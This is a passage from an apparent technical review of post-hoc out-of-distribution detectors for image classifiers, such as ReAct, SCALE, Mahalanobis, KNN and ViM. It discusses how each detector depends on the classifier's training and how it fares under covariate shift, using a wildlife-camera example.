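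Sun and colleagues set the clipping threshold c at a percentile of the activations on ID images, normally the 90th, so clipping affects only the largest 10%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, c was 1.00, and clipping reduced average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.41% with plain energy to 31.43%. Predicting labels from the clipped features would have reduced accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but they point out that using the original features for the labels avoids this loss.

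The clipping level c is a single number in the units of the activations it came from, so a change in their scale changes how many of them ReAct clips. If new conditions halved every activation, only those that used to exceed 2.00 would still reach c. The reported 95th percentile for this classifier is 1.50 and the 99th is 2.25, so ReAct would clip between 1% and 5% of the activations on known classes and behave more like plain energy. If the activations doubled, it would clip 35% of them. When Sun and colleagues set c low enough to clip that share, AUROC fell from 92.95% to 74.14%. A real shift would not change every activation by the same factor, but it can still leave c at the wrong level.

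ASH, short for activation shaping, avoids this stored number. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the percentile from the activations of each image separately. One version, ASH-S, works as follows:

1. Add up all the activations to get s₁.
2. Find the p-th percentile of this image's activations and set everything below it to zero.
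3. Add up the remaining activations to get s₂.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by exp(s₁/s₂).

ASH-P stops after the removal step. ASH-B gives all remaining activations the same value, chosen so that their total equals s₁. The percentile p is a setting, and the best values for ImageNet-1K were 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argue that the multiplication is what makes ASH work. Their detector, SCALE, removes nothing and multiplies every activation by the same factor:

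h′ = exp(r) · h, where r = s₁/s₂

Suppose a familiar image has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an unfamiliar one has 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 10, but the two largest add up to 7 in the first image and 9 in the second. This makes r 1.43 for the first and 1.11 for the second, and the factors 4.17 and 3.04. SCALE therefore boosts an image more when its activations are more evenly spread. Xu and colleagues assume that familiar images have more evenly spread activations, and derive this from a model in which their activations have a higher average relative to their variation.

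Scaling all the activations equally, for example by halving them, changes neither r nor the factor. Applying the factor can correct the order of the scores in the three-class example. If the night-time fox has a factor of 4.17 and the wolf 3.04, and the biases are zero, their energy scores become 12.52 and 9.98. But a shift that weakens most of the fox's activations and leaves a few strong ones would reduce its factor. If it also fell to 3.04, the wolf would again have the higher score, 9.98 to 9.12.

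The two papers report different effects from removing activations. Djurisic and colleagues report that removal alone, in ASH-P, improved on plain energy, with FPR95 falling from 58.41% to 50.32% on a ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues found that removal alone lowered AUROC steadily as the percentile rose. Both found that scaling helps a lot, with ASH-S reaching 22.80% FPR95 in Djurisic and colleagues' tests. SCALE also has the practical advantage that it multiplies all activations equally, so the logits stay in the same order apart from the effect of the biases, which it doesn't multiply.

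*Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) scales the logits instead of the activations, and it also requires no training statistics.

### Mahalanobis: distance from class averages

Distance scores compare an image's features with stored features from training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, store the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class averages, and which ones vary together. The score is

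M(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the training images varied more.

That weighting distorts the scores when a shift moves features in a direction that was nearly constant in training. Suppose the camera's detector has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average fox is at (0, 0). The second feature responds to infrared light. A daytime wolf at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25. A night-time fox at (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, and a night-time wolf at (3, 2) has 18.25. If the other class averages are further away, the detector ranks the two night-time animals correctly but ranks the daytime wolf as far more familiar than the night-time fox. A threshold set on daytime images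 would probably flag everything photographed at night.

Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance for every class. They also describe two optional additions. The first alters the pixels to raise the score, as ODIN does. The second combines scores from several layers, using weights fitted on validation images. Results reported under the name "Mahalanobis" can differ depending on which additions were used. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD images, the plain version detected 54.51% of the OOD images while accepting 95% of ID images. Using both additions raised this to 96.42%. The owners would also carry the fitted layer weights to the winter site.

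The stored averages also let the owners add a class without retraining the network. With labelled photographs of wolves, they could compute a wolf average and update the covariance. The network would still output only three labels, so they would have to take each photograph's label from the nearest class average instead.

### KNN: distance from training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on their features and found that it failed. Their KNN detector avoids it by comparing each new image with individual training images. It first divides every feature vector by its length:

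u = h / ‖h‖

It then finds the distance from the new image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored training vectors:

S(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The KNN experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, against 37.94% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did much better on house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%) but much worse on photographs of places (83.50% against 47.84%).

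Because KNN divides each feature vector by its length, its score is unaffected by any change that multiplies all the activations by the same factor. If night halved the fox's features, KNN would give it the same score as by day, while the energy score would fall from 6.02 to 3.20. But KNN also assumes that familiar inputs lie close to the training images and unfamiliar ones lie far away. If infrared light makes some of the fox's activations stronger and others weaker, its vector can move away from every stored daytime fox.

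With ResNet-50 features on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis stores about 2 million numbers for the averages and 4.2 million for the covariance, together roughly 1/400 of what KNN stores.

### ViM: combining features and logits

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses information that the final layer loses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) note that some changes in the features don't affect any logit, so no output score can detect them. Their detector finds the directions in which training features vary most and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside the space they span.

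Before use, the detector moves the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear from the formula for the logits. It then computes the main directions from the training features and stores them. For a new image, the length of the part outside those directions is the residual, R(x). A stored constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits:

α = (average maximum logit) / (average residual), both measured on training images

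The product α · R(x) acts as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. ViM adds it to the real logits, applies softmax and uses the probability of the extra class as a measure of unfamiliarity. With the sign reversed, the resulting ranking is the same as that of

S(x) = Energy(x) − α · R(x)

ViM can therefore correct the energy score's wrong ordering in the three-class example. The wolf's energy is 0.54 higher than the night-time fox's, so ViM ranks the two correctly whenever the wolf's scaled residual is more than 0.54 larger. Suppose the daytime fox has a scaled residual of 6, equal to its top logit, as the average training image does. Its ViM score is then 0.02. If its features halve at night, its scaled residual falls to 3 and its energy falls by nearly as much, so its score rises only to 0.20. The wolf ranks below the night-time fox if the wolf's scaled residual is above 3.54.

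The correction assumes that known animals stay close to the main directions of the training features. A night-time photograph of a fox, a known animal, can have activation patterns that never occurred by day, and these increase the residual. ViM would then subtract more from the fox's score and could do worse than energy. The constant α can also become outdated, because it depends on the average logit and residual of the daytime training images.

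### Stored statistics and access

If a service returns only probabilities, maximum logit and energy can't be computed, because softmax removes the logits' overall level. LogitGap can still be computed if the service returns all the probabilities with enough decimal places. Their logarithms differ from the logits by the same constant for every class, so the gaps between classes are unchanged. ODIN's temperature step would also work, but its change to the pixels requires access to the network.

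ReAct, KNN and ViM need the training images once, to compute their statistics, but not the labels. Mahalanobis needs both the images and their labels. After fitting, the owners can run any of these detectors without the original images. Every detector in the table also stores a threshold.

| Detector | Stored from training data | Settings | Access needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | nothing | none | top probability |
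| Maximum logit | nothing | none | logits |
| Energy | nothing | temperature, usually 1 | logits |
| LogitGap | nothing | none | logits or all probabilities |
| ODIN | nothing | temperature T, pixel change ε | logits and gradients with respect to the image |
| GradNorm | nothing | temperature, usually 1 | features and probabilities |
| ReAct | clipping level c | percentile for c | features and final-layer weights |
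| ASH, SCALE | nothing | percentile p | features and final-layer weights |
| Mahalanobis | class averages and shared covariance | optional pixel change and layer weights | features; image gradients if it changes pixels |
| KNN | normalised features of training images | number of neighbours k | features |
| ViM | main feature directions and constant α | number of directions | features, logits and final-layer weights |

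## How a score depends on the classifier it is attached to

Every score formula assumes that a classifier responds to familiar inputs in a particular way, such as with large logits, evenly spread activations or features close to those of the training images. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the classifier was trained. Two wildlife classifiers with the same architecture and species list may therefore need different detectors. Owners who bought their classifier may not know how the supplier trained it.

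### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

Krumpl and colleagues measured this dependence across 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet-1K. Some were trained on heavily altered images, and others on images designed to fool them (adversarial training). Some learned features by comparing images before learning the classes, and some followed recent training recipes for high accuracy. The researchers fitted 21 detectors to each classifier and tested them on eight OOD datasets, which included the usual near-OOD and far-OOD images as well as handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that mimic problems such as a broken sensor.

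They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD images explained 34.2%, the classifier alone 9.7% and the detector alone 7.1%. After accounting for how good each classifier and each detector is on average, the pairing of the two explained another 21.1%, more than the classifier and detector effects combined. When the researchers left out the near-OOD images, which are hard for almost every detector, the pairing explained about a third of the variation. A detector's average performance is therefore a weak guide to how it will do on a particular classifier.

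SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, followed by GRAM with 6.54. GRAM records how strongly pairs of feature channels activate together at several layers of the network. SCALE's results varied much more between classifiers than GRAM's. Like ASH and ReAct, SCALE did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower on the other classifiers than on that baseline. For fDBD, which measures how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes, the average drop was 2.17 points.

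Krumpl and colleagues conclude that SCALE and ReAct are specialists, and they recommend detectors such as KNN and GRAM for classifiers with unusual or heavily regularised training. In their ranking, however, an owner who knows nothing about the classifier's training would still get the best average rank from SCALE, but with a higher risk of a poor result.

### Why a more accurate classifier can be harder to monitor

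In this study, more accurate classifiers tended to give better detection only up to the accuracy of the original recipe, 76.19%. Below that level, accuracy and AUROC rose together (a rank correlation of 0.38), mostly because adversarial training lowered both. Above it, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), contrary to many researchers' assumption that a more accurate classifier also gives better detection. Calibration error, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from its actual accuracy, was also a poor guide to AUROC, with a correlation of −0.17.

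Some of the drops are very large, even though the negative correlation is small. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers and the FPR95 of two detectors, with iNaturalist photographs as the OOD images. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with other changes such as label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1.

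| Training recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit, FPR95 | ReAct, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Random scoring would give an FPR95 of 95%, so ReAct is close to useless on the most accurate of these classifiers. ReAct depends on a pattern seen with the original recipe, where familiar images have a nearly constant average activation and unfamiliar ones have lower and more variable activations. This pattern fades under the newer recipes, which also make the feature vectors shorter and less varied. TorchVision 2 increased the share of activations close to zero more than a hundredfold. The newer recipes also make the top logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more, probably because blended images and smoothed labels discourage the network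 from producing one very large logit.

Higher accuracy doesn't by itself lower a detector's AUROC. AugMix and MixUp both alter the training images and gave almost the same accuracy, but AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets was 89.72% for AugMix and 84.13% for MixUp. For TorchVision 2 it was 74.33%. Owners should therefore ask a supplier which training recipe it used, since they can't infer it from accuracy alone.

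These results probably understate the risk of copying a fitted detector from one classifier to another, because Krumpl and colleagues refitted every detector and chose new settings using a validation set that included OOD images.

### Scores that follow the classifier's mistakes

Some scores drop when the classifier gets a familiar image wrong. Krumpl and colleagues measured this by calculating AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly labelled ID images:

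| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Mislabelled ID images against OOD | Correct against mislabelled ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

This matters for the camera because a classifier usually makes more mistakes under new conditions. Overall AUROC is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. If the camera's detectors had these figures and the classifier labelled 90% of known animals correctly by day, MSP's AUROC would be 88.4%. If the classifier labelled 60% correctly at night and nothing else changed, MSP's AUROC would fall to 81.5%, while GRAM's would stay at 89.7%.

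MSP's sensitivity is also useful if the owners want to catch wrong labels as well as new species, because it flags many of the mislabelled foxes. GRAM's 50.03% in the last column is no better than chance, so it can't pick them out.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct do much worse on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50, while RMDS does better. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbouring patches of the image, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that takes an image's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole.

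Activation-shaping detectors likely fail in part because of the sign of the activations. In ResNet-50, the final features are never negative, so the ratio s₁/s₂ in ASH-S and SCALE is always at least 1. The final features of a vision transformer can be negative. With activations of 4, 3, −2 and −3, the total is 2 and the two largest add up to 7, so the ratio is 0.29 and no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

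Krumpl and colleagues also ran a small test on four transformers, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. KNN, RMDS and GRAM again performed fairly well, while the detectors that reshape activations did much worse. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets, but out-of-distribution inputs were no easier to detect with them.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer. They used four sets of small images for training. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. They reported groups of scores that were statistically tied for first place.

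On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit worked best for near-OOD images. For far-OOD images, the best scores were fDBD, CTM (which compares the direction of the feature vector with the class averages) and NNGuide (which uses nearby training examples). On the transformer, no single type of score was best for near-OOD images. For the middle and far groups, most of the best scores used a residual, as ViM does.

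The researchers trained VGG-13 from scratch but started the transformer from pretrained weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. They suggest that the geometry of the features matters more than the type of network. Late in training, networks often undergo neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards the class average and the final layer's weights line up with those averages. The measured mismatch between weights and averages, where zero is perfect alignment, was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer. Scores based on class averages or boundaries make sense when classes form tight, well-aligned clusters, but loose clusters provide less of the structure these scores use.

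Detectors tended to rank similarly on classifiers with similar geometry, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the type of training. However, nobody has yet shown that changing a classifier's geometry changes the ranking in the expected way.

### Classifiers trained on only one kind of image

ImageNet-1K contains animals, vehicles, food and furniture, but many classifiers in use receive only one kind of image, such as microscope images of tissue or satellite images of fields. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) report that detection can fail badly for these classifiers even when the OOD images are obviously different from the training images. When they tested a classifier trained on medical images with handwritten digits as the OOD images, FPR95 was 53%.

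Their explanation is that training discards whatever all the training images have in common. Knowing that an image is a microscope slide doesn't help tell one tissue from another, so nothing in training makes the classifier keep that information. But the detector needs it to distinguish a handwritten digit from a slide.

A follow-up, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, shows the mechanism in a model simple enough to solve. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is

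x = y·a + s

where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is everything unrelated to the class. The network computes features z = Ax and predicts the class from them. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, including those in A.

Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a adds to the penalty and does nothing to reduce the error, so the best solution sets it to zero. Now take an image from a different domain, shifted by an amount δ that is perpendicular to a. Its features change by

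Aδ = 0

The shifted image has exactly the same features as the original. No score computed from z can tell them apart, whichever formula it uses.

The 2025 paper makes a more general argument with mutual information, I(u; v), which measures how much knowing u tells you about v. It treats training as minimising

I(x; z) − β·I(z; y)

The first term measures how much information the features z keep about the image, the second measures how much they contain about the class, and β sets the balance. If the domain features x_d are independent of the features that determine the class, keeping information about x_d in z increases the first term without increasing the second. At the optimum, therefore, I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning z contains no information about x_d. Yang and colleagues call this outcome inevitable, but the proof assumes ideal compression, which they accept real training may not achieve.

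If collapse were complete, so that features carried no information about the domain, a change of domain alone would never alter a predicted label, and covariate shift would do no harm. Camera-trap classifiers lose accuracy at new sites, so their features must respond to at least some of the change.

### How complete the collapse is

In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues measured the collapse in ResNet-50 classifiers trained on eight narrow datasets: two kinds of tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They used the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary:

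r = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

where q_i is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, r = n. The features have 2,048 dimensions, but for colon tissue with six training classes, r was only 5.2. In six of the eight datasets, r was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks (308 with five classes) and waste (79 with six), whose images differ a lot within each class.

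They also derive a limit on how well KNN can work on such features. It says that the difference between the distributions of ID and OOD scores is at most

ε + 4τ²

Here ε is how much ID and OOD features differ along the main class directions, and τ² is the average squared length of the features' component outside those directions. When both are small, ID and OOD scores must overlap heavily. A similar limit applies to MSP and energy, because the final layer barely responds to anything outside the class directions.

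The limit applies only if OOD features also have a very small component outside the class directions. For the six strongly collapsed datasets, this component was still larger for OOD images than for ID images in 28 of 30 test splits. Some of the signal therefore remains, and a score that uses it can do better than one that doesn't. The researchers don't rule out a scoring rule that could recover it.

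The table averages results over the eight datasets. These FPR95 figures treat OOD as the positive class, so they measure how often known-class images are wrongly flagged as OOD. "Standard" is ordinary training, and "guided" is a remedy from the same paper.

| Detector | Different kind of image, standard | Different kind, guided | New class of the same kind, standard | New class, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
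| MSP | 51.31% | 42.18% | 73.01% | 66.72% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |
| KNN | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |

With standard training, Mahalanobis and ViM make about half as many false alarms as energy on a different kind of image. Both give weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary, which hold the remaining signal. Someone who can't retrain a narrow classifier can therefore still gain a lot by choosing a suitable score. Every detector does badly on new classes of the same kind, such as the wolf.

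The remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a second network called DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder that learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. It works as follows:

1. Run each training image through DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen, and subtract the average feature vector.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class averages. What remains describes things like style, texture and recording conditions.
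3. Train the classifier to predict the labels and, through an extra output layer, this remainder as well.
4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra layer, and attach any post-hoc detector to the classifier.

Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses, and it changed by less than half a point on four of the other datasets. The method adds no running time, but it changes the classifier's weights and needs labelled training images, so owners who have to keep their current classifier can't use it.

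### Frozen general-purpose encoders

Those owners can run a frozen encoder beside the classifier instead. Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a filter that applies the KNN score to DINOv2 features, with k = 50 and a threshold that lets through 99% of the training images. Images that pass then go to an ordinary detector attached to the classifier, such as Mahalanobis or ReAct. The classifier doesn't change, but the system must run a second network on every image.

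The second detector is necessary because the frozen encoder is good at detecting images of a different kind but poor at detecting new classes of the same kind. In the 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to DINOv2 features with frozen weights and again after fine-tuning (further training on the labelled images of the narrow dataset). On a different kind of image, FPR95 was 1.09% with frozen weights and 22.30% after fine-tuning. On new classes of the same kind, it was 81.21% with frozen weights and 68.30% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave the network more information about the classes but made it worse at detecting images from outside the domain.

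The weakness on new classes was extreme for colon tissue, where the frozen encoder flagged every known-class image at the threshold that caught 95% of images of new tissue types. The encoder also did poorly on photographs of food, which are much closer to what a general-purpose encoder learns from, with an FPR95 of 89.31% for new classes.

For the wildlife camera, a frozen encoder would probably detect infrared images easily but have much more trouble with the wolf. The filter could even make results worse, because it treats every image from outside the training domain as an unknown class. If its stored features came only from daytime photographs, it might flag nearly every animal at night, including the foxes. The filter is better suited to a hospital that wants to reject images of the wrong type than to a camera whose conditions have changed.

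A detector that reads only a frozen encoder has the advantage of not depending on how the supplier trained the classifier, and its stored features remain valid if the owners later replace that classifier. For the same reason, it can't use anything the classifier has learned about telling species apart.

Another option is linear probing, which means building the classifier on a frozen encoder and training only the final layer. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning did up to 7% worse than linear probing on shifted test data, even when it did better on ordinary data. This option suits new systems, because an existing classifier would have to be replaced.

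### Choosing a detector and its settings without OOD data

Krumpl and colleagues used example OOD images to search for the best settings for eight of the 21 detectors, including the percentile in ReAct, ASH and SCALE and the number of neighbours in KNN. The camera's owners have no such images, and tuning on the wrong examples could lead them to choose the wrong setting. The simplest solution is to use a detector with little or nothing to tune, such as energy, RMDS or GRAM.

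Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tuned their scores only on ID images. Their main measure, AUGRC, reflects how many errors get through as the system accepts more inputs (lower is better), so it can be calculated from the classifier's mistakes on ID images. Tuning this way is practical, but it assumes that settings good for finding mistakes are also good for finding new classes. GRAM shows that a score can be good at one task and not the other, since it can't identify mistakes at all but is still one of the better OOD detectors.

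They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier from eight measurements of neural collapse, which can be computed from only the training data and the classifier. They fitted one small model per detector on the VGG-13 results and applied the models unchanged to ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the same four datasets. The models shortlisted about eight of the 22 detectors for each classifier.

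The test compared the best detector on the shortlist with the best of all 22. For near, middle and far OOD images, the average gap in AUGRC was 0.93, 0.88 and 0.50. Always using CTM, the strongest single choice, gave gaps of 2.08, 3.56 and 2.57. This comparison overstates the shortlist's advantage, because a user would still have to pick the best of its eight detectors without any OOD images. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer comparison, and their gaps were 1.46, 1.38 and 1.43. The measurements therefore provide useful information, but much of the apparent gain comes from counting only the best of eight detectors.

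The prediction also worked only between similar networks. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and on fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists were about as good as random ones. For classifiers built on frozen self-supervised encoders, the method failed on far-OOD images. The owner of a modern pretrained classifier can't yet rely on it. They would learn more from a few dozen labelled photographs of unfamiliar animals, even if those are not the species that eventually appear.

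## Separating new classes from familiar classes that look different

At the winter site, a useful detector must score a night-time fox (a new class) higher than a night-time wolf (a known class). Many published tests are harder because only the known classes look different from the training images. The equivalent here would be scoring a daytime fox higher than a night-time wolf, which a detector that reacts to darkness would get wrong. Tests that alter both groups are closer to conditions at the site, but there are fewer of them.

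### Full-spectrum evaluation

Jingkang Yang and colleagues introduced full-spectrum evaluation in 2022 because existing benchmarks either left out shifted known-class images or counted them as out-of-distribution. One of their three benchmarks uses a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The known-class test images are 10,000 ordinary MNIST digits and 35,330 shifted ones, which come from images of house numbers and a second collection of handwritten digits. The new-class images, which are not shifted, include notMNIST, a set of letters on a similar background.

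With only ordinary digits as in-distribution data, the energy score had an AUROC of 99.67% against the letters in notMNIST. Adding shifted digits to the in-distribution data lowered it to 25.49%. Shifted digits make up 78% of the known-class images in the second test, and the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for ordinary and shifted digits, weighted by their share of those images. The two figures therefore imply that a shifted digit scored higher than a letter in only about 4% of pairs.

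The same experiments show that a detector can do well on a standard test for the wrong reason. One score uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, computed across the image. These statistics describe style, such as contrast and texture, and contain little information about which digit an image shows. Yet this score reached 99.79% on the standard test against notMNIST, slightly better than the energy score.

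Their own detector, SEM, tries to subtract the style. It assumes that an image's final features x combine a part x_s that depends on the class and a part x_n that depends on style, and that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(x_s) · p(x_n)

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n) = log p(x_s)

The detector estimates p(x) from the last layer's features and p(x_n) from the first layer's means and standard deviations, fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each. Some invented numbers for the camera show the idea:

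| Photograph | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, day | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Wolf, day | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| Fox, night | −16 | −10 | −6 |
| Wolf, night | −20 | −10 | −10 |

Both foxes score higher than both wolves after the subtraction, whereas without it the night-time fox scores lower than the daytime wolf. But the correction is exact only if darkness lowers both terms by the same amount. If darkness lowered the fox's log p(x) by 10 instead of 6, the night-time fox would score −10, no higher than the daytime wolf.

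On the full-spectrum digits test, SEM averaged 88.47% AUROC on near-OOD images, compared with 31.56% for energy. Log p(x) alone reached 87.28%, so subtracting the style score added only 1.19 points. The subtraction helped more on far-OOD images, raising AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%, but the style score alone did better (72.58%). On a benchmark of everyday objects, SEM's near-OOD lead over Mahalanobis was only about three points (75.73% against 72.50%).

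SEM as tested is also not strictly post-hoc, because the researchers trained the classifier for ten more passes through the data to sharpen the style estimate. Without this training, SEM's AUROC on the digits test was 83.03% for near-OOD images and 56.65% for far-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues applied the full-spectrum design to ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. They added 50,000 shifted images to the 45,000 ordinary ones and kept the same new-class images. The shifted images include 10,000 with digital corruptions such as blur and noise (ImageNet-C), 30,000 in other styles such as paintings (ImageNet-R), and 10,000 from a new round of image collection (ImageNet-V2).

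The table gives near-OOD AUROC. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of images in each group. SHE is a post-hoc detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Method | Ordinary known images | Ordinary and shifted together | Shifted known images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | about 47% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | about 50% |
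| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | about 53% |
| MOS | 72.85% | 66.17% | about 60% |

The three post-hoc detectors performed close to chance at distinguishing shifted images of known classes from unshifted images of new ones. The ranking of the methods also reversed, with MSP the best of the four on ordinary images and the worst once the test included shifted ones. An owner who relied on the standard results would have chosen the detector whose performance fell most.

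MOS had the smallest drop of any method in the benchmark, but it requires sorting the classes into groups and training the classifier to use them. Retraining also produced the benchmark's best full-spectrum result, 69.66% for SHE on a classifier trained with AugMix.

The scores held up better on far-OOD images. GradNorm fell from 90.25% to 83.49% and MSP from 85.23% to 72.32%. These averages may not apply to a camera, because three fifths of the shifted images come from ImageNet-R, and a painting of a fox and an infrared photograph of one differ from a daytime photograph in different ways.

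### Shifted known classes against unshifted new ones

William Yang and colleagues compared shifted images of known classes directly with unshifted images of new classes, leaving out ordinary images of known classes. They needed new-class images that differ from ImageNet-1K in little besides class, so they built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. The images in both collections were gathered by the same procedure.

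They removed several kinds of class from the larger collection:

- The 1,000 known classes and any broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert", for example, can contain pictures of ice cream, a known class.
- All organisms, because the hierarchy behind the labels mixes biological and everyday terms. It doesn't link "herbivore" to "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle.
- Classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. If a classifier knows only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and it is then unclear whether a cat is new.
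- Classes that people can't tell apart from known ones in photographs, such as viola and violin.

The last step took 20 hours of manual selection and 6 hours of review, and left 31,807 images in 637 classes. None of these classes is an animal, so the results apply to the wolf only by analogy.

The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC, always with ImageNet-OOD as the new-class images. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the known classes.

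| Detector | Ordinary images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
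| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, all nine detectors fell below 50%. They scored a known object in an unusual style as less familiar than an ordinary photograph of a new object. On ImageNet-C, five stayed slightly above 50%, and the four that fell below all use stored statistics from the training data.

MSP had the highest AUROC on all three shifted sets. On ordinary images, the newer detectors led it by at most 0.9 points. Their lead was larger on OpenImage-O, a new-class dataset from a different source, where ASH-B scored 90.1% and MSP 84.6%. With ImageNet-OOD as the new classes, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind MSP. Much of ASH-B's advantage on OpenImage-O therefore probably comes from covariate shift between that dataset's photographs and ImageNet's.

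One objection is that a drawing of a dog may simply be further from the training images than a photograph of a capacitor. To check, the researchers measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a separate network trained on other photographs without labels. They then split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct were still better at flagging ImageNet-R images than the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. This result depends on distances computed with the separate network, which may not match those computed with the classifier.

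They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier still labelled it correctly, with a probability of 98% instead of nearly 100%. Before the zoom, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, MSP ranked it above 95.3% of them, energy above 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. This is a single image, but any animal can cause a similar change by walking towards a camera.

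### Detectors on untrained networks

If a network has not been trained, every input is equally new to it, so a detector attached to it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. William Yang and colleagues tested this with seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights.

The results were close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD but not on corrupted images. The detectors rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy images as familiar, so their scores depend partly on how an image's pixels vary, even before the network has learned anything.

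This only partly explains how trained networks behave. The untrained networks tended to score ImageNet-R images as familiar, while the trained ones scored them as unfamiliar, so training must account for the low scores of drawings and paintings. Both the network's structure and its training may contribute to the effect of blur.

### Detecting wrong labels instead of new classes

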